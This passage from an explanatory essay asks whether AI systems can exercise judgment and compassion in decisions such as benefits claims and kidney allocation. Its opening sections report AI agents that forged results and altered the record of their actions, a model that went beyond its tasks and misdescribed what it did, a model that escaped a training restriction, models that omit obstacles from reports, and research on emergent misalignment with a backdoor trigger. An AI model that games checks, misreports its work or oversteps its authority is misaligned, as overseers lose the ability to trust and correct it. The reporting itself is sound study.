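Honest work scores higher than forgery only if k is more than 4. If the file can't be settled properly, honest work scores zero, and forgery scores worse than giving up only if k is more than 6. The developers could instead award points for a well-founded report that the file can't be settled, but they would need to know which files those are. ExploitGym's developers accidentally included impossible targets, and METR notes that these aren't always easy to identify.

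Penalties may also teach a model which parts of its output people check. The July agents tried to change the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in changing their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR isn't sure why, but one explanation it suggests is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models may have learned to disregard the chance that a scorer will read them.

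It is still unknown whether reward hacking during training led to the attack. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the research model. Reward hacking during training might be expected to make agents search determinedly for a pass mark on an impossible task, but they could have other reasons to search.

Training a model on one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave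 no such answers. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

The researchers' comparisons narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flaws themselves seem to have mattered less than what they implied about an assistant that would slip them in unasked. The researchers also trained a version of the model to write flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase, and its other answers went bad only when the phrase was there. Somebody who tested that model without knowing the phrase would have found little wrong.

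Most of the model's answers stayed ordinary even on the selected questions, and few developers would deliberately train on such material. But an agent rewarded for forging documents also practices deceiving the people it works for. If the effect of this training spreads as it did with the code, the agent would cause harm in other ways too.

### A shelved model and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, it went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

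The model was also less prone than its predecessors to what OpenAI calls laziness, or slackening when a task became difficult. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company faced a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. In the benefits office, a persistent agent would chase a missing hospital letter through two departments, but its persistence might also lead it to log in with a colleague's password when the second department didn't reply.

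Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further reinforcement learning. The company had also just paused training of its most capable models because of a separate incident on 20 September, when a different model that was supposed to be training offline got past a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by November the company had resumed training with the models' internet access cut off.

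OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its own report on the models' abilities, risks and tests. According to the card, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

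GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved, had fallen short on two points, one of which was candour about its own work. The model OpenAI did release is less candid about its work than GPT-6 Astra, although it may still be more candid than GPT-6.1. When a model leaves problems out of its report, the manager loses the chance to fix them. If an agent reports that it has dealt with 400 files but doesn't mention that 30 of the letters wouldn't open, the manager has no reason to look for them.

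### How common is it?

Some of OpenAI's own figures are encouraging. In its simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the company's Sol model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a test based on the circumstances of the July incident, which checks whether the model leaves a planted weakness alone while it works on difficult ExploitGym problems.

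Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had reduced ten alignment failures. This is again a developer's account of its own work. It suggests that effort will reduce failures once somebody has identified them. That is a reason for optimism about reward hacking in particular, since researchers have known of it for years.

Gray Swan, an outside start-up that says it pays for its public assessments itself, tested how often models cheat an evaluation across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its most capable model for complex professional work, so its low rate counts against the simple claim that stronger models cheat more. Differences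 this large probably depend a lot on how each developer trains its models.

The 0.8 per cent rate should not be applied directly to an office, because most files offer less temptation to cheat than a scenario built to reveal cheating. If the rate did hold, 50,000 files would produce 400 falsified results. A low rate of one kind of misconduct also doesn't guarantee a low rate of another, since the model that cheated least is one of the two that became more likely to omit obstacles from their reports. thezvi thinks that unchanged scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is falling behind, because the challenge is growing and the tests are becoming more misleading, partly because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

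The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less favourable result for GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI did in its coding simulation. Mint reports that in the institute's simulations, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a target through software the target depends on. The findings are compatible because a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse when the work involves hacking.

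System cards also contain risk ratings that developers assign to their own models. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, and it is the first model the company has released with a "High" rating for the ability to help improve AI systems. These ratings measure what a model can do, not how often it exceeds its instructions, but a more capable model can do more harm each time it oversteps. An agent that can break into well-defended systems and oversteps once in ten thousand tasks may be more dangerous than a weak one that oversteps every day.

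## Does a machine that reaches the same verdict judge in the same way?

Suppose the benefits office finds a system that reads every letter, reports every obstacle, and accepts or refuses the same late applications as its best caseworker. The office still doesn't know whether the system weighs the same considerations she does. This makes no difference on files like those it has already handled, but the two could reach different verdicts on an unfamiliar file. Some critics of computing think no program could weigh things as she does, because judging a case is different from calculating an answer.

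### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum's 1976 book relies on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's short summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computational activity that somebody can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgment, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. On this account, comparing two dates is deciding, while settling whether a hospital stay excuses a late form is choosing.

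The political theorist Hannah Arendt had drawn a similar contrast in 1971, in an essay on the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of American policy in Vietnam. She thought human affairs were too unpredictable for formulas, and criticised officials who put percentages on the risks and returns of each action. She wrote that they "did not judge; they calculated". *Judging Computation* lists her among the writers whose ideas Weizenbaum acknowledged in his book.

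But the officials Arendt accused of calculating were people, and they had not handed the war to a computer. A caseworker who refuses every late form by reflex isn't judging either. So the contrast between judgment and calculation doesn't by itself separate humans from machines, and Weizenbaum needed a further argument to do that.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that because a computer gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world, its intelligence must always be "alien" to ours in a certain range of human affairs. A computer might therefore reason better than any doctor and still be unsuited to choosing between two patients. Weizenbaum also opposed psychotherapy by machine, however well it performed, because he feared that it would lead patients to regard themselves as objects.

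McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, had written a hostile review of the book. In his *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he answered the argument from experience with the example of people who are both deaf and blind. They experience the world very differently from others, yet can develop a surprisingly similar view of it. This shows that two minds can understand each other without sharing every kind of experience. It shows less about computers, because a deaf and blind person still gets hungry, has a family and will die. Language models, which neither man had to consider, complicate the matter because they learn from an enormous amount of writing about hunger, families and death without experiencing any of them.

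McCarthy also objected to blaming logic for bad results. When a program gives wrong answers because somebody put wrong assumptions into it, he wanted to criticise the assumptions. That makes sense for the one-line program that refused the woman in hospital, since an office can fix it by adding an exception. But correcting the assumptions works only if somebody can state the right ones.

### Judgment that nobody can write down

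In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) draw on Aristotle, for whom a virtuous person sees the right thing to do, does it, and feels good about doing it. Such a person has practical wisdom, which includes noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, and settling conflicts between them. Wood and Rebera call this capacity "uncodifiable", meaning that it doesn't reduce to applying rules. They allow that even an experienced person may need rules when it is unclear what to do, but treat such cases as exceptions.

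Most of their examples are military. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant whom soldiers can lawfully attack, but miss something that would make a good soldier ask whether attacking is right. They add that nobody could train the system on every factor that might affect a decision to kill.

They argue that these capacities can't be codified because, if people could write them down as rules, they could put the rules into the machine and probably would have done so by now. This is persuasive against written-out algorithms, since the office's programmer can add exceptions for years and still not have written down what the caseworker knows.

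A trained model doesn't need anybody to write the rule down, because it learns patterns from examples. Trained systems recognise faces, though nobody can state the rules for recognising a friend's face. So the fact that nobody can codify judgment doesn't show that no machine can learn it. The remaining objection is that training can't cover everything, which is also true of people. The caseworker hadn't met every possible excuse when she started the job. Her judgment is good if what she learned from earlier cases extends properly to later ones, and we can test a machine the same way.

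Weizenbaum's defenders could reply that a trained network is still a computation, so it decides but never chooses. Wood and Rebera go further and say that machines don't even decide, but only "execute processes". These may be good definitions, particularly when somebody has to take responsibility for a death. But they don't help the benefits office, because by definition a computer would fail to choose no matter how it handled the files. The office needs to know whether the system responds to the same considerations as a good caseworker, and whether it still does when the facts are new.

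Saying that good judgment can't be put into words also has a drawback. Weizenbaum had written that anyone with a secure sense of their own identity doesn't need to ask how to act. McCarthy disliked the sentence because such vague standards attract people who want to judge whether others meet them, although he accepted on rereading that Weizenbaum had no such ambition. Weizenbaum had meant that nobody needs an expert's guidance on moral questions. Still, McCarthy's worry applies to the benefits office. If a caseworker can't say why she refused one late form and accepted another, the applicant can't tell whether her decision was wise or prejudiced.

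### Choosing between two patients

To study these questions, researchers have asked people to choose which of two patients eligible for a transplant gets the only available kidney. Participants read a short description of each patient, which might include the patient's age, how much they drink, and how many family members depend on them.

Real allocation in the United States is different, because a national network keeps the registry and designs the policy, subject to medical and practical constraints that the task leaves out. The task does keep a choice between values, with no answer that everybody must accept. Because it reduces each patient to a handful of facts, it is about as easy to model as a moral decision can be. If simple models of judgment fail here, they are unlikely to do better on a benefits case with a long file.

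Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public while they worked through such choices and explained their reasons. The participants differed in which facts they thought mattered and in how they used the same fact. Ten applied a threshold or some other adjustment. For example, a person might care whether a patient has any dependants but not how many. Some dropped facts to make the choice easier, and some gave each patient points for the facts in their favour.

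Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some noted that more information about a patient might change their decision. The standard way to model a person's moral preferences is to show her many pairs of options, record her choices, and fit a formula to them, usually a weighted sum of the facts. This method assumes that her preferences already exist and don't change. If she changes her mind halfway through, the modeller has two sets of answers and no rule for choosing which to copy.

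Keswani and colleagues want a machine to copy the "normative essence" of a decision, which includes how someone deliberately combines the facts, but not careless or inconsistent answers. This distinction is good but hard to apply from the outside. Earlier studies found that people's answers to the same pair were unstable over time. A person might change her answer because she was tired the second time or because she had thought of something new, and only the latter change belongs in the model.

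The twenty interviews show that these habits exist and that a weighted sum would misdescribe some of the people it was supposed to represent, but they can't establish how common any of this is among the public.

### Modelling one person's rules

Several of the same researchers then tried to build a better kind of model. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) model each person separately and divide their decision into two stages. In the first, the person adjusts each fact. They might ignore drinking, treat dependants as "none" or "some", or give each extra year of age less weight as patients get older. How they adjust one fact can depend on another, so drinking might matter only for younger patients.

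In the second stage, she combines the edited facts. One way is to tally how many favour each patient, which is quick but can be crude. For example, one patient might be 90, not drink and have one dependant, while the other is 18, has one drink a day and has no dependants. Someone who favours younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with dependants would tally two to one for the 90-year-old.

Another method gives each patient a total score, s, and makes the higher-scoring patient the more likely choice:

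P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

P(A) is the probability that she picks patient A over patient B. This is the Boltzmann formula for the clerk's choices, reduced to two options with β set to 1. P(A) is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A's score is higher by 1.

Cousins and colleagues derive this family of models from a few requirements on comparisons. One of them, complementarity, is that the order in which a person sees the two patients should not affect the choice. They present the requirements partly as a description of how people compare things and partly as a standard for doing it well, and accept that people will sometimes violate them.

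Tests of the method used artificial data and real people's kidney choices, the latter from datasets of 15 and 40 participants. Its predictions were about as accurate as those of earlier models, or better. This is useful because a person can read and dispute the model's rules. A weighted sum can't represent a threshold, and a neural network might learn one but leave it hard to find among its weights.

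The accuracy figures don't show that people decide in the way the two-stage models describe. If a two-stage model and an ordinary one predict someone's choices about equally well, we can't tell from their accuracy which better describes her thinking. The better evidence for thresholds and tallies comes from the interviews, where people described using them. People can be wrong about how they think, but their descriptions are a kind of evidence that recording more of their choices might never provide.

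### Where two good models part

Suppose two models decide who gets a kidney, and both favour younger patients and patients with dependants. The first takes ten years off a patient's age for each dependant. The second takes off ten years in total if the patient has any dependants. Each model gives the kidney to the patient with the lower adjusted age.

| Pair | Patient A | Patient B | Model that counts each dependant | Model that asks if there are any |
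|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past case | Aged 30, no dependants | Aged 55, no dependants | A | A |
| Past case | Aged 40, one dependant | Aged 35, no dependants | A | A |
| Past case | Aged 60, one dependant | Aged 45, no dependants | B | B |
| New case | Aged 50, three dependants | Aged 30, no dependants | A | B |

In the new case, the first model adjusts patient A's age to 20 and the second adjusts it to 40. Patient B's age stays at 30 in both. If each ten years of adjusted age is worth one point in the formula above, the first model gives patient A a 73 per cent chance of the kidney and the second gives patient A a 27 per cent chance.

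Both models fit the record perfectly, and would also fit a thousand more cases in which no patient had more than one dependant. They give different answers on the fourth pair because they reflect different concerns. Someone who thinks about everyone a death would harm has a reason to count dependants, but someone who thinks a patient with a family to look after has a special claim may see no reason to count past the first. A modeller could find out which concern a person has by showing her the fourth pair or asking her why dependants matter.

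This was easy to arrange because the example has two candidate models and they differ in an obvious place. Nobody has a list of the rules a large trained model might have learned, so nobody knows which pair to try.

### Language models and fourteen pairs

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the task. They used 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human participants. In nine pairs, the patients differed in only one respect: age, drinking or dependants. In the other five, they differed in two or more, so choosing required a trade-off. Each model completed the series 60 times, in the order the human participants had seen.

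When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly chose as the human majority did, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices departed from the majority's when dependants were involved. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, while most people favoured those with more. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models agreed with most people when patients differed only in dependants, but not when age and drinking differed as well. Testing these three models on one fact at a time would have missed that disagreement.

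Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking of the family's loss as well as the patient's, and that some models give such relationships less weight. That would explain the choices, but the choices alone can't confirm it, for the same reason that the clerk's record could not show what she valued.

The models also answered far more uniformly than people did. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31 per cent of human answers went against the majority. Among the eight models with a reported figure, the share ranged from 0.24 per cent (two answers in 840) for Llama 3.3 to 6.19 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

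This comparison is between many people and one model asked many times, and a single person asked 60 times would presumably also be more uniform than a crowd. But hospitals would also ask one model many times. If a hundred doctors would have disagreed about a pair of patients, one model consulted a hundred times would give nearly the same answer every time, and nobody reading the answers would learn that the case was contested.

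In another part of the study, the researchers added a third option that let the respondent decline to choose, for example by tossing a coin. People used it, but the models usually picked a patient anyway. The researchers then trained models further on a small number of human decisions. These models came closer to people's choices and expressed indecision more often, but they still didn't match the pattern of people's uncertainty.

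It isn't obvious what matching people's verdicts would achieve. Suppose 83 people in 100 would give the kidney to patient A and 17 to patient B. A model that always answers "A" hides the disagreement. A model trained to answer "B" 17 per cent of the time reproduces it, but about one patient A in six then loses the kidney to a random draw, which none of the 100 people voted for. A coin toss is different when someone has judged the two claims equal and chosen the toss as a fair way to decide between them. When people disagree about a pair, it would be more useful for the model to show the disagreement and the reasons for it, and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

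### When the wording changes the answer

If a system responds to the considerations in a case, rewording the question should not change its answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this with language models and samples of the American public in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first experiment used 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting.

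In a second experiment, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", but people did not. Both biases reappeared with everyday dilemmas adapted from posts on the discussion site Reddit.

To see why the second bias matters, suppose a hospital has provisionally assigned a kidney to patient A. One doctor asks a model, "Should we give it to patient B instead?" and another asks, "Should we leave it with patient A?" A model that leans strongly enough towards "no" will answer no to both. Each answer could come with a fluent, sensible explanation, so a doctor who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious. The omission bias would be harder to notice in the benefits office. If the software refuses late forms by default and a model advises on whether to step in, a model biased towards inaction will tend to let the refusals stand.

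The researchers also compared models before and after the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. If so, developers who wanted a helpful and harmless assistant also gave it a moral leaning they did not intend. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and changes in training may have reduced the biases or introduced others. The test costs little, and a hospital could run it on any model it was considering.

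### If the verdicts match, do the reasons matter?

The best argument for looking only at verdicts is that a patient who needs a kidney is not obviously worse off because a machine reached the right verdict in an unfamiliar way. Much of how people decide isn't worth preserving anyway. They tally and ignore facts because their attention is limited, and a machine that can weigh every fact doesn't need to imitate them. If a system agrees with careful human judges on every case anyone has thought to try, insisting that it also think as they do could mean rejecting a more consistent decision-maker because it thinks differently. This argument is strong where the cases are routine and the record is long.

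A machine can match the human verdict only if there is one. In the contested kidney cases, people disagree, each with reasons. A hospital can't defend its choice to the patient who loses by appealing to agreement, so it has to appeal to the reasons. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Lima and others in which people expected an AI system to justify its moral decisions to the same extent as a human. Cousins and colleagues quote a participant in the kidney interviews who worried about differing priorities: "what they might think should be ranked as priority, I may not".

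The fourth row of the table shows the other difficulty. Agreement on past cases supports a prediction about new ones only if the system responds to the same features of a case as people did, or if the new cases closely resemble the old. Defenders of verdicts can reply that more testing will sometimes catch the differences, but testers would have to think of cases like the patient with three dependants before they occur.

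The argument for reasons is therefore the stronger one, but it supports a narrower demand than critics such as Weizenbaum made. A machine can give weight to the fact that an applicant could not have applied in time without copying the caseworker's mental steps or shortcuts, sharing her experience or having her feelings. But it must give that fact weight because of what it means for the applicant, in the sense that its answer changes when the meaning changes and not when only the wording does.

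A hospital might reasonably let a system decide the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees and send the rest to a committee. The obvious way to save work would be to have the system sort the pairs too, but the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested would have sorted them poorly, since they seldom declined to choose even when they had the option.

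## Can a machine carry compassion into a decision?

A machine may be able to give weight to an applicant's excuse without having a caseworker's feelings. It is harder to accept that a machine could be compassionate without them, because most people think of compassion as partly a feeling. If a decision is compassionate only when whoever makes it feels something, a program without feelings can't make a compassionate decision, however well it treats the applicant. People also use "empathy", "compassion" and "mercy" loosely, though each requires something different of the decision-maker.

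### Empathy, compassion and mercy

*Empathy* can mean sharing another person's feeling or understanding it, and a person can do one without the other. A caseworker who reads the hospital letter may feel some of the applicant's fear about the rent, or may simply work out that anyone who comes home from hospital to no income will be afraid. To make the decision, she only needs to understand the fear. Sharing it may help her see it, but isn't enough to make her kind. Understanding it isn't enough either, since a swindler can understand a victim's fear very well.

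*Compassion* is concern that moves a person to help. It can show in a phone call to the applicant as much as in the decision itself. A concerned person also looks for problems nobody asked her to look for. A machine could do all this without feeling concern, but something else, such as an instruction or a habit acquired in training, would have to make it look for those problems. Developers would find this behavior hard to reward, because the needs that matter most may be missing from the applicant's file.

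*Mercy* is leniency where a rule allows harshness. The woman in hospital doesn't need mercy, because her excuse is a good reason to accept her form. The man who forgot the date and has nothing to eat has no excuse, so if the office accepts his form, it gives up something it was entitled to insist on. Someone can do that coldly, on principle, so mercy depends less on feeling than on authority. It also has to respond to a particular person. A program that accepts every form up to fourteen days late isn't merciful, because it only applies a later deadline, and neither is one that accepts one late form in ten at random.

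### The case for feeling

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), argues that the response is not enough, because AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not know "from within" what love, work or responsibility mean. He writes that they also have no conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or answer for the consequences. He accepts that they can simulate empathy and that even imitated advice or friendship can sometimes help people. But he warns against fully delegating decisions about jobs, credit or public services to systems that do not know compassion, mercy, forgiveness or "the hope that people are able to change".

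A system that scores people on their records can learn that people with certain histories often change. But a caseworker acting on hope may give somebody a second chance before there is any evidence of change, partly to make the change possible.

Leo also holds that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person, so it is not calculation. He concludes that people must not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines. He is writing about war, whereas an office can usually reverse its refusal of an application, though perhaps not before the applicant loses her home. He still thinks it is important to instil values and sound judgment in AI systems as far as possible.

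If machines have no experiences, they do not feel compassion, but their decisions could still be compassionate unless such decisions require the feeling. Leo's argument from responsibility applies whether or not machines have feelings. He describes compassion, mercy and forgiveness as "real political actions", and fears that they will fade from view when an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody answers for the selection. A reader can accept this argument without sharing his theology. It applies especially to mercy, because only somebody with authority can waive what a rule allows.

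He also doesn't think aligning AI with human values is enough. In paragraph 107 he argues that whoever controls the systems will impose their own moral vision, unless people can openly discuss the ethical frameworks involved and hold them to shared standards of social justice. Making the systems kinder would not answer this objection. A harsh caseworker affects only her own files, and an applicant may get a kinder one next time. If a developer decides how lenient a model should be and 500 offices use it, that decision affects every applicant in all of them, and most won't know that anyone made it.

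The psychologist M. J. Crockett, in *What AI Can't Know* (2026), argues from Buddhist ethics that nobody can program compassion. On this view, people acquire ethical wisdom through their bodies and relationships, "warm hand to warm hand". Crockett suspects that the wish to build a perfectly good AI comes from the same grasping for right answers that Buddhist teaching tries to loosen. Crockett also says that Anthropic consults Buddhist scholars about training Claude, and that OpenAI's chief executive wrote to the Dalai Lama for advice.

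In an essay, Crockett recalls lying in the grass with a beloved teacher who was about to have heart surgery, and remarks that "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot". This seems right when the help is someone's company, because a machine that says the same words doesn't supply the same thing. But an applicant who needs money by Friday needs a different kind of help. How people learn compassion also doesn't settle whether a system could learn in another way to respond to hardship as they do.

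*There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People* (MacCleery, 2026) makes a more scientific version of the case. It cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion. Many could still analyse a problem and explain the trade-offs, but could not reach a decision, or at least not a good one. MacCleery concludes that reasoning without feeling leads to bad decisions. The patients are good evidence about how human brains make choices, but weaker evidence about programs, which have no trouble reaching a decision and might reach good ones by other means.

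### The excuse a forecast leaves out

In *The Empathy Gap*, D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney (2022) are more specific about what a machine would miss. Their example is a letter to a newspaper advice column from a woman called GH. In 2016 she missed three payments on a student overdraft while living with an abusive partner who controlled her money. She left him, moved hundreds of miles away and repaid the debt at £60 a month. The default stayed on her credit file, and her low score kept her from buying a home for herself and her son. The columnist saw that GH was not to blame, but the scoring system had recorded only the missed payments.

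More data might not help. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people who miss three payments go on to default again, whether the cause was carelessness or a controlling partner. Separating the two groups wouldn't improve a system's forecasts of default, so it would give GH the same score as a careless borrower. Data can also improve a forecast without giving a reason to excuse anyone. For example, a lender might find that people in Tottenham repay less reliably when the local football team is losing.

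D'Cruz and colleagues therefore distinguish predicting what a person will do from assessing whether that person is trustworthy. A friend who fails to meet you at the airport because his partner needed an ambulance may still be trustworthy. If he turns up only because a radio programme happened to mention airports, he was just lucky. The researchers argue that an assessor has to take up the other person's point of view to tell such cases apart. They add that people take a low score as a judgment of their character, and that people who expect distrust may begin to behave in ways that deserve it.

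The lender could reply that it forecasts losses and does not judge anyone's character. A default costs it the same amount whoever was to blame, so if it lends to people in GH's position on better terms, somebody has to cover the extra losses. Recognising her excuse is a matter of fairness to her, but it does not settle who should pay: the lender, its other customers or the taxpayer.

The claim that no existing system could recognise a moral excuse now looks outdated. A current language model would very probably classify the abuse GH suffered as an excuse if given her letter, because people have written so much about abusive relationships. D'Cruz and colleagues ask for more than the right answer, since they think only conscious beings can project themselves into someone else's position. But GH's complaint was about the default on her file and the home she couldn't buy. A system that reliably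 recognised excuses like hers, including unfamiliar ones, would have resolved that complaint if the lender had acted on them.

They also suggest a better use for forecasts. A court that predicts someone will miss a hearing might jail that person until the date, or it might send a taxi voucher and a text reminder. The court shows compassion, or fails to, in how it responds to the same prediction.

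### Bloom's case against empathy

Shared feeling may be a poor guide to decisions even in people, as the psychologist Paul Bloom argued in his 2016 book *Against Empathy: The Case for Rational Compassion*. D'Cruz and colleagues quote him as saying that empathy's "spotlight nature renders it innumerate and myopic". People guided by empathy focus on one person, respond poorly to differences in how many people are affected, and give little weight to harm to everyone else.

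Suppose the benefits office has £1,000 left in its emergency fund and five applicants who each need £200. Four have sent in forms, and the fifth has just been crying on the telephone. A caseworker still upset by the call might, out of real feeling, award the fifth applicant £600, which would leave the others with £100 each, half of what they need.

Empathy also favours people who resemble the person feeling it. D'Cruz and colleagues accept this, and they accept that forecasting models often beat human judges. In one study they cite, a model that used only a defendant's age and past missed court dates was better than almost all bail judges at predicting who would fail to appear. They argue that empathy's narrow focus makes it wrong for distributing disaster relief but right for understanding why one person acted as she did. A benefits office does both kinds of work, so the telephone call may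 be the best way to find out why the form was late but a bad way to decide how to divide the fund.

Bloom and D'Cruz later wrote *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) with Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues. The paper sets aside whether a machine can have empathy and argues that its expressions of empathy can help the people who receive them. In their own informal trials, ChatGPT did not tire, did not favour one ethnic or religious group over another, and cited norms of fairness when it declined to put someone first. People grow reluctant to empathise over time and will break fairness norms for someone they feel for. However, the trials covered only what one chatbot wrote, and it did not have to divide a fund.

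The underlying argument is that help benefits the recipient whatever the helper feels. The man who forgot the deadline can eat on the day the payment arrives, even if no one at the office thought about him. Bloom and his co-authors also warn that a machine that expresses sympathy for everyone may encourage somebody who is exploiting his family, and that people who leave sympathy to machines may get worse at it themselves.

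### How people rate a machine's sympathy

Experiments on AI and empathy mostly ask people to rate written replies. Inzlicht and colleagues describe a study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions from an internet forum with those of verified doctors, and judged ChatGPT's bedside manner better. The people who had asked the questions did not rate the answers, and might have judged them differently.

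*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that tested how a reply's supposed source affects people's response to it. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-generated reply, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. When participants suspected, without prompting, that a supposedly human writer had used AI, they rated the reply lower.

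The effect held across replies of different lengths, delays and models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that when participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human, and that some would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than take an immediate one from a chatbot.

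The 2026 review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds that raters score AI-written language as more empathic than human language, but score a text lower when they think an AI wrote it. It also finds that people still prefer human empathy. Desmond Ong, a researcher in this field, told the Association for Psychological Science in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that part of the "AI advantage" comes from availability, since a chatbot will answer at two in the morning and never gets tired. The preference for people is also strong in medicine. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026), 26 of 36 patients and supporters interviewed about software to support transplant decisions presumed that empathy was uniquely human.

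Rubin and colleagues' result counts against the view that only the response matters. If people value equally good words less when they come from a machine, they want something besides the words, and a likely explanation is that they want somebody to mean them. When people are being comforted, the feeling behind the response seems to matter to them.

None of these experiments measures whether a decision is compassionate, because participants only rated or chose replies, and nobody's benefits depended on them. An office could send the woman a warm letter about how frightening her time in hospital must have been and refuse her claim in the last line, or it could send a note that reads "Form accepted, payment Thursday". Raters asked about empathy would probably prefer the letter. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* raises a similar problem in medicine and calls for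 research on patient outcomes as well as on how replies sound to raters.

### Thirty-one judges and GPT-4o

An experiment on judges comes closer, because it required a ruling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The judges and the model had the same materials, which Rapoport, writing with a federal judge, lists as the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute.

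The case came in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent (how courts had decided earlier cases) or went against it. The researchers could therefore compare versions that differed only in how the defendant was portrayed or only in whether the decision followed precedent.

The judges were influenced by whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically, and much less by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent closely, and the defendant's portrayal did not affect its rulings. Law students in the same experiment behaved more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

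The size of the effect in judges is uncertain because there were only 31 judges across four versions, or about eight per version. The effect may also be modest. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the defendant's character influenced the judges "at the margins".

Posner and Saran then tried to get GPT-4o to behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that they had Claude draft and then edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary attributes this to the model's architecture, but a few unsuccessful prompts can't show that. The cause might equally be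 GPT-4o's training, which a developer could change.

### Newer models

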